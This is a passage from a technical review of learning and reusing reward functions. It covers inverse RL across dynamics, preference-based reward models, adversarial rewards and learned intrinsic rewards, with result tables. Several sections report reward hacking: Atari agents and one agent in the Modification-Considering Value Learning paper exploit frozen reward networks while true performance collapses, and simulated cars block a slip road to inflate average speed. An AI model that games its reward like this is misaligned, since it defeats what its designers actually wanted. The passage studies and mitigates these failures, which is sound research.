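The information in step 2 comes from the curvature of the optimal soft value as the weights θ change. This curvature measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a change in the weights. It is zero for shaping and for changes to the reward in unreachable states.

Suppose θ has two components, and the learner has collected 100 units of information about the first and 4 about the second. Dynamics A would add 10 units about the first and none about the second, while dynamics B would add 1 unit about the first and 2 about the second. The largest relative gain is 10/100 = 0.1 for A and 2/4 = 0.5 for B, so the learner chooses B, although A offers more information in total.

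The same gain, multiplied by the squared size of the confidence region, bounds how much return a new agent would lose under those dynamics. Step 4 therefore chooses the dynamics with the largest bound. Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the largest loss under any of the available dynamics falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent directions of θ the demonstrations can reveal, but not on how many dynamics are listed. A longer list only lengthens the warm-up, and the result holds only if the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds.

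For dynamics that aren't on the list, the bound has an extra bias term for the parts of θ that matter under the new dynamics but that no environment on the list can reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce this term, so reducing it requires a list with environments that reveal more of those parts.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using lists of ten dynamics. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations. Losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In the "evenly different" lists, every pair of dynamics differs by a similar, large amount. In the "unevenly different" lists, some dynamics are nearly redundant and others are unlike all the rest.

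| | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments' dynamics differed evenly, using several environments mattered much more than how they were chosen. When the dynamics differed unevenly, taking the environments in turn was hardly better than copying the expert's actions in a single environment. In both cases, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than the copied policy. The usual argument for learning a reward, that it transfers better than a policy, therefore didn't hold here until the learner had seen more than one environment.

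The largest saving came in a test with 100 random mazes. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100, hence the paper's claim of "up to five times fewer demonstrations". But that result came from the version without a warm-up, which the theorems don't cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Nobody can calculate the required length of the warm-up in advance, because it depends on the unknown θ, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget for the warm-up. They suggest that the method works with a shorter warm-up than the theory requires.

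The active method often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. A soft-optimal expert then wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. A person in an impossible maze might give up or try to leave the way they came in, and the method would wrongly infer a preference from this. Villin and colleagues prove that an expert who departs from the assumed model adds an error in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is. However, all their experts were simulated and fitted the model. The environments were also small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave neural rewards to future work.

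### Neural rewards and abstract states

In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) use two environments to find out which parts of a robot's continuous state matter. Their example is simulated ants with different disabled legs. The legs move differently in each environment, but the torsos of ants that run well move similarly, so a reward based on the torso should work for all of them.

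The method finds such features with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each state into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the state from them. Gui and Doshi use one encoder for all the environments but a separate decoder for each. This encourages the encoder to represent what the environments have in common and leave the differences to the decoders. A discriminator compares the expert with the training agents using only the compressed states, and its output guides the reward network as in f-IRL. The finished reward takes the original state as input.

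Gui and Doshi learned rewards from two versions of a robot, then used them to train new SAC agents on a third version with different legs disabled. The table gives the average true return.

| New agent trained with | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 2683.81 | 947.00 |
| f-IRL | 3582.10 | 1598.24 |
| Abstract states | 4745.59 | 2917.92 |
| Expert in the new environment | 7589.52 | 5554.23 |

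AIRL and f-IRL learned from the same two versions, so the abstraction provided a benefit beyond that of the extra data. Performance relative to the expert fell from 79–89% of the expert's return in the original environments to 63% on Half-Cheetah and 53% on Ant in the new one. Gui and Doshi point out that their agents did as well in the new environment as in the old ones, but the expert scored much higher there. No theorem guarantees that the encoder discards only what is specific to an environment. The method is also limited to state-only rewards, unlike the identifiability results.

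*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), a follow-up, tests transfer when the goal changes as well as the dynamics. The demonstrations covered several combinations of dynamics and goals, and the new task used a goal and dynamics that had each appeared in the demonstrations, but never together. The 2025 method reached 96–98% of the expert's return on four simulated robots when only the dynamics varied, but only 50–57% when the goals varied too. Its single encoder had to represent both kinds of variation and didn't separate them.

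ConTraIRL uses one encoder for the dynamics and another for the goal, and adds their contributions to get the reward. Training pulls together the dynamics codes of states that share the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the goal codes of states that share the same goal, whatever the dynamics. This raised the score on new combinations of dynamics and goal to 93–97%. The method needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the current phase of the task, and these results also used 20% of the states from an expert's trajectory in the new task. The learned reward depends heavily on those expert states, since on Half-Cheetah the score fell from 95% to 53% with half as many and to 4% with none.

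### Demonstrators who want different things

All the identifiability results above assume that every demonstrator has the same reward. If one driver prefers the left lane and another the right, an algorithm that fits a single reward to both may find one that favours the middle. Chang, Kyi and colleagues (2026), in *Do as the Romans Do*, propose keeping what the demonstrators have in common, such as avoiding crashes, and separating it from their individual preferences. Their method, GRID, splits the reward of each demonstrator p into two parts:

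R_p(s, a) = R_general(s, a) + R_specific(s, a, ω_p)

Here ω_p is a short list of learned numbers that describes the demonstrator. The equation doesn't determine the split, because the specific part could represent the whole reward and leave the general part at zero. Chang and colleagues prevent this by making the specific network much smaller and adding a training term that favours a large general part. When they removed both measures in a simple test, the general reward collapsed to zero. When they restored only the training term, some of the shared structure still ended up in the specific part. The split therefore depends on the sizes of the networks as well as on the demonstrators.

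The main test used a driving simulator with three drivers who all wanted to go fast and avoid crashes but each preferred a different lane. A new agent trained only on the general reward lasted 37.9 steps on average before crashing or reaching the time limit. Agents trained by behavioural cloning and AIRL on the mixed demonstrations lasted 31.7 and 30.4 steps, and the original drivers lasted 33.0. The new agent also spread its time more evenly over the lanes.

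Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents to prefer a fourth lane that no driver had favoured. GRID's agent again did better than the other two, with a return of 34.9, compared with 29.9 for cloning and 24.3 for AIRL. But an agent first trained to prefer one wrong lane reached 34.0 after the same fine-tuning, so most of the benefit may come from avoiding contradictory demonstrations.

The comparison also favours GRID because it received each driver's actual reward from the simulator, while cloning and AIRL had to learn from behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that IRL could supply the rewards instead, but haven't tested this. Each inferred reward would then include its own unknown shaping term. GRID can't distinguish shaping terms from preferences, so any shaping shared by the inferred rewards could end up in the general reward, along with the dynamics of the road where the drivers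 learned.

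## How the training agent leaves its mark on the reward

A learned reward can depend on the agent trained alongside it, even when all the demonstrators want the same thing and the environment never changes. This is clearest when the reward is learned from people's comparisons of pieces of behaviour, because the training agent produces most of those pieces.

### From comparisons to a reward

In the loop described earlier, the training agent acts, a labeller compares segments of its behaviour, the reward network trains on the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new reward. McKinney and colleagues ran this loop on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large forces. The agent acted at random at first. In each round, a program randomly picked pairs of 50-step segments, and a simulated labeller compared them using the Bradley–Terry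 model with the true reward.

Suppose the labeller prefers segment σ₁ to segment σ₂, and the current network gave that choice a probability of P. Write R for a segment's total learned reward. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

(1 − P) (∇R(σ₁) − ∇R(σ₂))

Each update raises the rewards in the preferred segment and lowers them in the other, with larger changes if the choice was unexpected. States in neither segment contribute no term to the update. Their rewards still change because all states share the network's weights, but no data correct any errors in them.

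The training agent determines which states appear in the segments, and it learns to seek states that the reward network already rates highly. If a state's rating is too high, the agent goes there, the labeller rejects the result and the next fit lowers the rating. The agent avoids states that are rated too low, so those errors can persist. As the agent improves, it also supplies fewer examples of bad behaviour.

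### More training for one agent, worse results for the next

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the agent trained between rounds of questions. Each run had 50 rounds, and the agent trained for 20,000 steps per round in one setting and 160,000 in another, for totals of 1 million and 8 million steps. The labeller made 2,000 comparisons in both settings. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the finished rewards and trained five new agents on each, using the same algorithm as before.

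As the training agent trained longer, its own true return rose, but the true returns of the new agents fell. Choosing rewards by the training agent's return would therefore have favoured those that worked worse for new agents.

The segments compared in an example run with 1 million steps ranged from bad running to good, while nearly all of those in a run with 8 million steps showed good running. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the network from the longer run overfits to good running and was trained on too little data from the transition between bad running and good, which every new agent has to go through. They didn't test this directly, for instance by adding bad segments to the longer run's dataset and retraining.

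A reward network can go wrong in this way even when its labels are perfect. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks on the true reward of each transition, but only on transitions from an expert's runs. One network closely matched the true reward on those transitions but computed a quite different function. In a changed environment, it would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroys the goal, although the true reward for doing so is zero.

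Data from beginners alone can also cause problems. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) fitted a reward model to data from early in training, then froze it while the same agent kept learning. This worked in tasks where the early data already captured the true reward. But in one run the agent exploited the model's errors, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The other random seeds were unaffected, and the effect on average performance was not significant.

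### Spurious rewards where the agent seldom goes

Another task from McKinney and colleagues is a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. Training agents mostly stayed there, so the reward network had little data about the outside half.

In this task, McKinney and colleagues calculated the soft-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of having the new agents learn by trial and error, so a bad result means that the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour. With single reward networks, some new agents did much better than the corresponding training agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

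McKinney and colleagues then used ensembles of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the networks' normalised outputs to get the reward. Every new agent now did at least as well as its training agent. The training agents' own scores hardly changed, so testing them alone would have shown almost no benefit from the ensemble.

The explanation here has more direct support than the one for Half-Cheetah. Maps of the learned rewards show that a single network can give high rewards to places outside that the data barely cover. If such a reward is higher than any inside, the best policy is to go and collect it. Averaging five networks reduces these errors because the networks tend to make different ones. If the errors were independent, the average's typical error would be about 45% (1/√5) of a single network's. Averaging doesn't remove errors that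 all five networks share or supply the missing comparisons. The Half-Cheetah experiments used single networks, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have helped there.

Training the first agent for longer did no such harm in a smaller task, a 10 × 10 grid with a reward in one corner. New agents did slightly better than their training agents, and more training didn't change this much, although the learned reward eventually drifted further from the true one. McKinney and colleagues suggest that gradual damage is unlikely in such a small grid because the training agent either finds the best policy in every round or fails to explore at all. It may also matter that the new agents were produced by an exact calculation over the whole grid, which doesn't need a reward that guides a learning agent step by step.

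Both grids are tiny, and the true reward in Half-Cheetah is a simple linear function. McKinney and colleagues warn that ensembles and shorter training might not help in larger problems, where failures may have other causes.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. The agents first learned from human demonstrations. A reward network that took the screen as input then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of under two seconds. A program that knew the true score labelled most of the comparisons.

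To test the rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although these new agents had a finished reward from the start, they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

During training, the new agents' predicted reward rose dramatically while their game score fell, because they had found loopholes in the reward network. Their failure was therefore not simply a matter of being unable to find rewards, although exploration is hard in all three of those games. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward, because the labeller could then no longer mark such behaviour down.

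Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true rewards on the play of trained agents. The networks learned from the program's labels were reasonably accurate in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge, so they had not simply failed to fit their data. But this check covers only the situations a trained agent reaches, so it can miss loopholes that a new agent finds.

The training agent can also affect the reward through human labels. The labellers were told to judge only the outcome of a clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, presumably to encourage it. Instead, the reward network learned "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

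### Repairing a handwritten reward

If the training agent's behaviour leaves gaps in the data, one response is to start from a reward that already covers every state. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a flawed reward written by a person and use comparisons to learn a correction:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

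In one task, a fleet of self-driving cars has to keep traffic flowing where a slip road joins a motorway. The handwritten reward is the average speed of the vehicles, and the cars learn to maximise it by blocking the slip road.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward. A labeller then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. The correction g is a neural network, and its training loss has three parts:

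- The usual Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the corrected reward agree with the labeller.
- A penalty on any correction to a pair of trajectories that the handwritten reward already ranks correctly.
- For pairs that it ranks wrongly, a penalty on any correction to the preferred trajectory.

Suppose the handwritten reward gives 10 to a trajectory that blocks the slip road and 6 to one that lets cars merge, but the labeller prefers the one that lets cars merge. Adding 5 to the merging trajectory or subtracting 5 from the blocking one would reverse the ranking. The third part of the loss penalises the addition, in proportion to 5² = 25, but not the subtraction, so the network learns to lower the reward for blocking. This suits handwritten rewards that score some bad behaviour too highly. Both penalties fade over the rounds so that the comparisons can still correct other kinds of error.

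Without the penalties, the learned reward depended on the reference policy's behaviour. In a small grid where the agent has to water tomatoes, the reference policy watered only some of them. The labeller usually preferred its trajectories early on, so the ordinary loss gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did. New policies then went to the same tomatoes and ignored the rest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the reference policy's skill mattered little, since performance was largely unchanged when they replaced the policy with a randomly initialised one. They conclude that the important factor is which states and actions the policy covers. This fits the Half-Cheetah result, where the missing data seemed to be examples of bad behaviour.

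Using only these comparisons can also stop the repair too early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses once among four options. After one correction, the agent picks a better option than the reference policy does. The labeller now agrees with the handwritten reward, so learning stops, even though the handwritten reward undervalues an even better option.

They also tested whether new agents could learn from the repaired rewards. Policies trained from scratch with new random seeds came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic task and in two others, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. When the researchers trained these policies for longer than any policy had trained during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually got worse in the insulin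 task.

The repaired insulin reward was good enough for an agent whose training stopped early enough. Its flaws were in behaviour that the policies had not reached during the repair, but that new agents reached with more optimisation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as the policies used in the repair. That works for an agent trained with a new seed, but a stronger algorithm could optimise the reward further in the same number of steps, and replacing an agent with a stronger one is a main reason for reusing a reward.

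The method also depends on a handwritten reward that contains some useful information. When it started from a random network instead, it didn't reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. Simulated labellers provided all the labels by comparing whole trajectories.

### Why the last adversarial reward can mislead a beginner

The training agent also affects the rewards learned by adversarial methods, which use no labeller. GAIL's final discriminator reflects only the remaining differences between the expert and a nearly finished policy, so it may no longer penalise the mistakes of an agent early in training.

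Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they train on new data. To test this, they ran GAIL on Half-Cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate agent on the true reward, kept its behaviour from every stage, from beginner to expert, and scored all of it with each saved discriminator.

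The final discriminator was better than early ones at recognising the faults in good running, but worse at recognising bad running. It could no longer distinguish bad running from the demonstrations and gave it higher rewards than good running, so an untrained agent learning from that reward would have an incentive to keep running badly.

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) confirmed the problem. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with a GAIL-based method, then trained new agents on the final reward in the same environment. On Ant, the new agents ended with a negative true return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they plateaued well below expert performance.

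They trace the failure to the shortcut of updating the policy only slightly between changes to the reward. Older IRL algorithms train an agent to completion on each candidate reward before adjusting it, so every candidate goes through a retraining test. With the shortcut, no agent ever has to learn the whole task from any one version of the reward, so there is no guarantee that one could.

However, the late AIRL rewards that Zhang and colleagues tested all trained new agents well. AIRL has an advantage because its learned function, unlike GAIL's discriminator, can stay fixed while the policy changes.

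### Using data from every stage of training

A simple remedy is to save the training agent's old trajectories and keep training the discriminator on them. Luo and colleagues tried this with GAIL. They also tested their own method, DARL, which instead saves old discriminators and averages their rewards. It saves one discriminator every five iterations, so after 500 iterations it averages about 100.

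They trained new agents on each reward in environments with altered gravity. After every policy update, they checked whether the learned return and the true return had moved in the same direction. The table gives the share of updates in which the two returns did so. A reward unrelated to the true one would score about 0.5.

| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
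| GAIL with saved trajectories | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Saved trajectories helped on three of the robots but made results worse on Half-Cheetah. DARL did far better on all four, and new agents trained on its rewards came close to those trained on the true reward. However, DARL also differs from GAIL in that it compresses each state and action into a code that carries as little information as possible about the next state, so that the reward can't easily store the old dynamics.

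Further tests on Half-Cheetah separate the effects of the two changes. Without the restriction on the code, the averaged reward could still train a new agent under the original gravity, but not under altered gravity. Averaging over more saved discriminators generally gave better results. So averaging seems to reduce the reward's dependence on the training agent, while restricting the code seems to reduce its dependence on the dynamics.

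A plain average can give the wrong reward late in training, though. Suppose an early discriminator gives +1 for braking, because the policy at that time never braked, and a late one gives −0.2, because the policy had started to brake slightly too often. The average is +0.4, which suits a beginner but would encourage a nearly trained agent to brake too often. Luo and colleagues leave better ways of combining the rewards to future work.

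Sapora and colleagues combine three measures in a method they call IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from all past policies as well as the latest one.
- Five discriminators train alongside five agents, and the reward is the average of their outputs.
- From time to time, the method resets an agent's policy to random weights, less often as training goes on.

The resets bring untrained agents back into training, so the reward has to work for them before it is frozen. New agents trained on IRL++ rewards did significantly better than those trained on the ordinary final reward, although they learned slowly on Walker and Ant. They also did better than behavioural cloning when the researchers made 5% of actions random or changed the lengths of the robot's limbs. Because IRL++ also includes stronger regularisation, the main comparison doesn't show how much each measure contributes.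 *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps traces from earlier iterations for a similar reason when it learns rewards for language models.

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) changes the discriminator's task to separating successful trajectories from failed ones, regardless of which agent produced them. A trajectory's correct label stays the same as the agent improves, and saved trajectories ensure that the discriminator always has examples of both kinds.

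For tasks with several stages, such as reaching for a cabinet door, pulling it open and letting go, they train one discriminator D_k for each stage k. It separates trajectories that got beyond that stage from those that didn't. The reward for arriving in state s′ during stage k is

R(s′) = k + ⅓ tanh(D_k(s′))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one, while the second term guides the agent within a stage. Mu and colleagues reused such rewards on robot tasks with objects that had not appeared in reward learning, in a benchmark with over 1,000 variants of three tasks. New agents learned better from these rewards than from simple rewards for success, and on some tasks they matched agents trained on handwritten rewards. But the method needs a signal for task success and, in multi-stage tasks, another for the current stage, and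 many uses of IRL have neither.

f-IRL, which keeps the reward in a separate network from the discriminator, needs no success signal. The retraining test by Ni and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a method can train an agent and a reward side by side and still produce a reward that works from scratch.

### Learning the reward without a training agent

Some recent methods for controlling humanoid robots remove the training agent from reward learning. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) argues that a discriminator's rewards keep changing and are arbitrary in regions that neither the demonstrations nor the agent's behaviour covers. NEAR instead trains a generative model on recorded motions and uses it as a fixed reward, which is higher for movements that resemble the recordings.

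*FMP* (2026) and *PFM-HR* (2026) also train the model without a policy, so the finished reward is not shaped by one, and engineers can reuse it with different policies and tasks. In FMP, however, the learned reward covers only the style of movement, and a separate reward defines the task.

Without a training agent, nobody finds the reward's mistakes before reuse, either. Mu and colleagues point out that agents can easily exploit rewards learned only from fixed data by entering states that the data don't cover. A training agent finds some of those states while the reward can still be corrected.

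Even so, a reward learned this way can describe much of a task. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) recovered a reward for navigating mazes from models of behaviour and trained PPO agents on it from scratch. These agents earned about 74% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward function, while a random policy earned almost nothing.

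## Rewards learned to help an agent learn

The methods so far aim for a reward that describes the task, so any trace of the training agent in it is a flaw. Other research starts with a reward that already describes the task, called the extrinsic reward, and learns a second one, called the intrinsic reward, to help a particular agent learn. Researchers still judge the agent by the extrinsic reward. A common handwritten intrinsic reward is a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. A learned intrinsic reward is deliberately fitted to its agent, so it may not help a different one.

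### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function evolution should build into an animal. They start with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. The agent trains on a candidate reward r in an environment drawn from the distribution, which produces a life history h. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

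r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

The agent never trains on F. For an engineered agent, F is the extrinsic return, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the designer uses the extrinsic reward as r.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each step on which the animal was not hungry, and eating relieved hunger for only one step. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, and many of them produced fitter agents than rewards based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it encouraged drinking. Every reward that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst, but some made drinking so attractive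 that the agents ate too little.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents trained on it spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

The positions of the food, water and boxes changed from one life to the next, so the best rewards encoded only what held in every environment, such as the usefulness of water. Each agent had to learn for itself where the water was.

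### Why the best reward depends on the learner

An agent that could work out all the consequences of its actions would find out about water from the reward for food alone. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a separate intrinsic reward helps because real agents have limits, and that the best reward compensates for those limits.

They tested agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. From the worst position, the bird had to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. A bird that looked fewer steps ahead sometimes saw no reward in any direction and moved at random.

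The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago. It makes a bird that plans only a few steps ahead search the corridors systematically. At some planning depths, a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for eating. The bonus didn't help at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depth 8 and above, where rewarding only eating already produced the best behaviour.

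Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited agent never gains from a separate reward, and Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) derives this from the definitions. An unlimited designer can choose any rule that maps the agent's history to its next action. The best such rule already achieves the highest possible expected extrinsic return, including through any worthwhile exploration, so changing the reward cannot improve on it.

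The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent received a reward of 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but to catch a fish it had to carry a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning this took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit from it, and the best intrinsic reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward did the opposite. When the agent took random actions more often, fishing became harder to learn, and the best reward switched at longer lifetimes.

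Reusing the reward for a 25,000-step lifetime in an agent that lives for 50,000 steps would therefore teach it to avoid the better food, even with the same task, environment and learning algorithm.

Some intrinsic rewards carry over when the new agent has the same limitation. Sorg and colleagues built two environments that the agent's internal model couldn't represent correctly. One had a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two positions apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. In both cases, the best rewards penalised places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent took the long way round. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

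| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| Best agent that takes the long way | 90.3 | 82.6 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other environment because it was a rule for calculating a penalty from the new agent's own prediction errors. A map of the dark room would have been useless near the fan.

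### Differentiating through the agent's learning

Trying thousands of rewards one by one is feasible only when each has a few adjustable numbers. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) instead improved the reward by gradient ascent while the agent was acting. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the idea to agents that learn a policy by gradient ascent. Its method learns a reward for one agent in one task and uses only the return within an episode (a single attempt at the task).

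Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, optimise the reward over an agent's whole lifetime, which contains many episodes. Each lifetime begins with a random policy and a task drawn from a distribution. If η stands for the weights of the reward network, the objective is

J(η) = E[ G_life ], where G_life = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are *extrinsic* rewards, and the expectation is over starting policies, tasks and the lifetimes that result. Early failures count, so the best learned reward makes new agents learn quickly as well as end up with a good policy.

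The inner loop trains the policy, with weights θ, on the intrinsic reward. After an action a in state s, the update is

θ_new = θ + α G_η ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where α is the learning rate and G_η is the intrinsic return over the rest of the episode. Actions followed by a high intrinsic return become more likely. The outer loop then changes η in the direction of the meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through the policy's own updates:

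∇_η J = E[ G_life,t · ∇_θ log π_θₜ(aₜ | sₜ) · ∇_η θₜ ]

The last factor measures how a slight change to the reward network would have changed the policy's weights at step t. The middle factor measures how those weights affect the probability of the action the agent took. G_life,t is the extrinsic return from step t until the end of the agent's life, so it shows whether making that action more likely was a good idea.

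Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and the logistic function of a single weight θ gives the probability that it takes the right-hand one. θ starts at 0, so the two doors are equally likely, and α is 1. The agent takes the right-hand door and receives an intrinsic reward η, which is also 0 at first. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is 0.5, so the update adds 0.5η to θ, and ∇_η θ is 0.5. On its next attempt the agent takes the right-hand door again, and its extrinsic return from then on is 2. This contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the meta-gradient, so the outer loop raises the intrinsic reward for that door. If the return had been −2, the outer loop would have lowered it.

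An agent's lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through only five, and train a second network to predict the extrinsic return over the rest of the lifetime.

Both networks are recurrent, so they keep a memory of earlier inputs. The reward network takes as input the agent's entire history, including its states, actions, extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes. It can therefore reward the agent for entering a room the first time but not the hundredth, which an ordinary reward function based only on the current state can't do.

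### What the learned rewards encouraged

In Empty Rooms, a grid of four rooms, each agent had to find an invisible goal. The goal stayed in place for the agent's lifetime of 200 episodes and moved for the next agent. The learned reward encouraged new agents to visit unexplored squares until they found the goal, then to return to it without exploring further. These agents learned faster than agents trained on the extrinsic reward, with or without a standard bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

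Another task, Random ABC, put three objects in a 5 × 5 room and ended each episode when the agent touched one. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the program drew new values for the objects: between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. A sensible agent never touches B, tries A and C once each, and then keeps choosing the better one. The learned reward led new agents to do almost exactly this. In one example, where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the network first encouraged the agent to try whichever of the two it had not yet visited, then favoured A from the third episode on.

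The ordinary policy in these tests had no memory of earlier episodes except through its weights, and the reward network supplied that memory. When Zheng and colleagues limited the network's input to the current step, performance fell sharply. Training the network on each episode's return instead of the lifetime return also made results worse in Random ABC, because a first visit to A that gave a low reward then counted as a mistake, even though it revealed what A was worth.

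The reward network could also prepare the agent for regular changes in the task. In one version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to give negative rewards for the choice that was still best. This made the policy more random, and the agent recovered quickly once the values changed.

### Reuse with new actions and new algorithms

Zheng and colleagues tested reuse in Random ABC. They froze the reward network and trained new agents with different controls. Some had left and right reversed, as well as up and down. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. The frozen reward helped both kinds of agent. The researchers think this is because it responds to changes of state, not to the actions that caused them.

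New agents could also learn from the reward using a different algorithm, Q-learning, which learns action-values and picks the action with the highest one. The reward had come from training actor-critic agents, which learn a policy directly and use value estimates to guide the updates.

The researchers compared transferring a learned reward with transferring a policy. RL² trains a recurrent policy over many lifetimes to adapt to new tasks through its memory. MAML learns starting weights from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. When nothing had changed, both did well from the first episodes because they had already learned to move around the grid, while an agent with the learned reward started from a random policy. RL² did better overall, although agents with the learned reward eventually came close to it and outperformed MAML.

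With reversed controls, both transferred policies did badly. Neither method of transferring a policy has an obvious way to add new actions or switch to Q-learning. So learning a reward was slower than transferring a policy when the new agent resembled the old one, but more useful when the agents differed.

The comparison is limited evidence about reuse, because all the reuse tests took place in one small room with episodes of at most ten steps. The tests changed how the agent moved but kept the same room and range of possible tasks. Learning the reward took 200,000 updates, each averaged over 64 simulated lifetimes, and the paper doesn't test whether the approach would work for a robot.

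The reward network also needs the extrinsic reward as an input throughout the new agent's life. In Random ABC, it can favour A over C only because its input includes the rewards that the agent received for touching them. The network contains a strategy for finding out what the task is, so it can't replace the reward that defines the task.

### Reward networks found by evolution

The meta-gradient requires an inner learner whose updates the outer loop can differentiate. Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using an evolution strategy. Their paper contains the experiments on small control problems mentioned in the opening section. Each round of the outer loop has four steps:

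1. Make 16 copies of the reward network and add random noise to the weights of each.
2. Train a new agent from scratch on each copy.
3. Score each agent in the real task. The score counts the training steps it needed to solve the task, plus a penalty if it fell short.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise that produced the best scores.

Only the scores pass from the agents to the outer loop, so any learning algorithm can run inside it. Ferreira and colleagues compare four ways of using a network Φ, where r is the real reward:

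- r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), ordinary potential shaping
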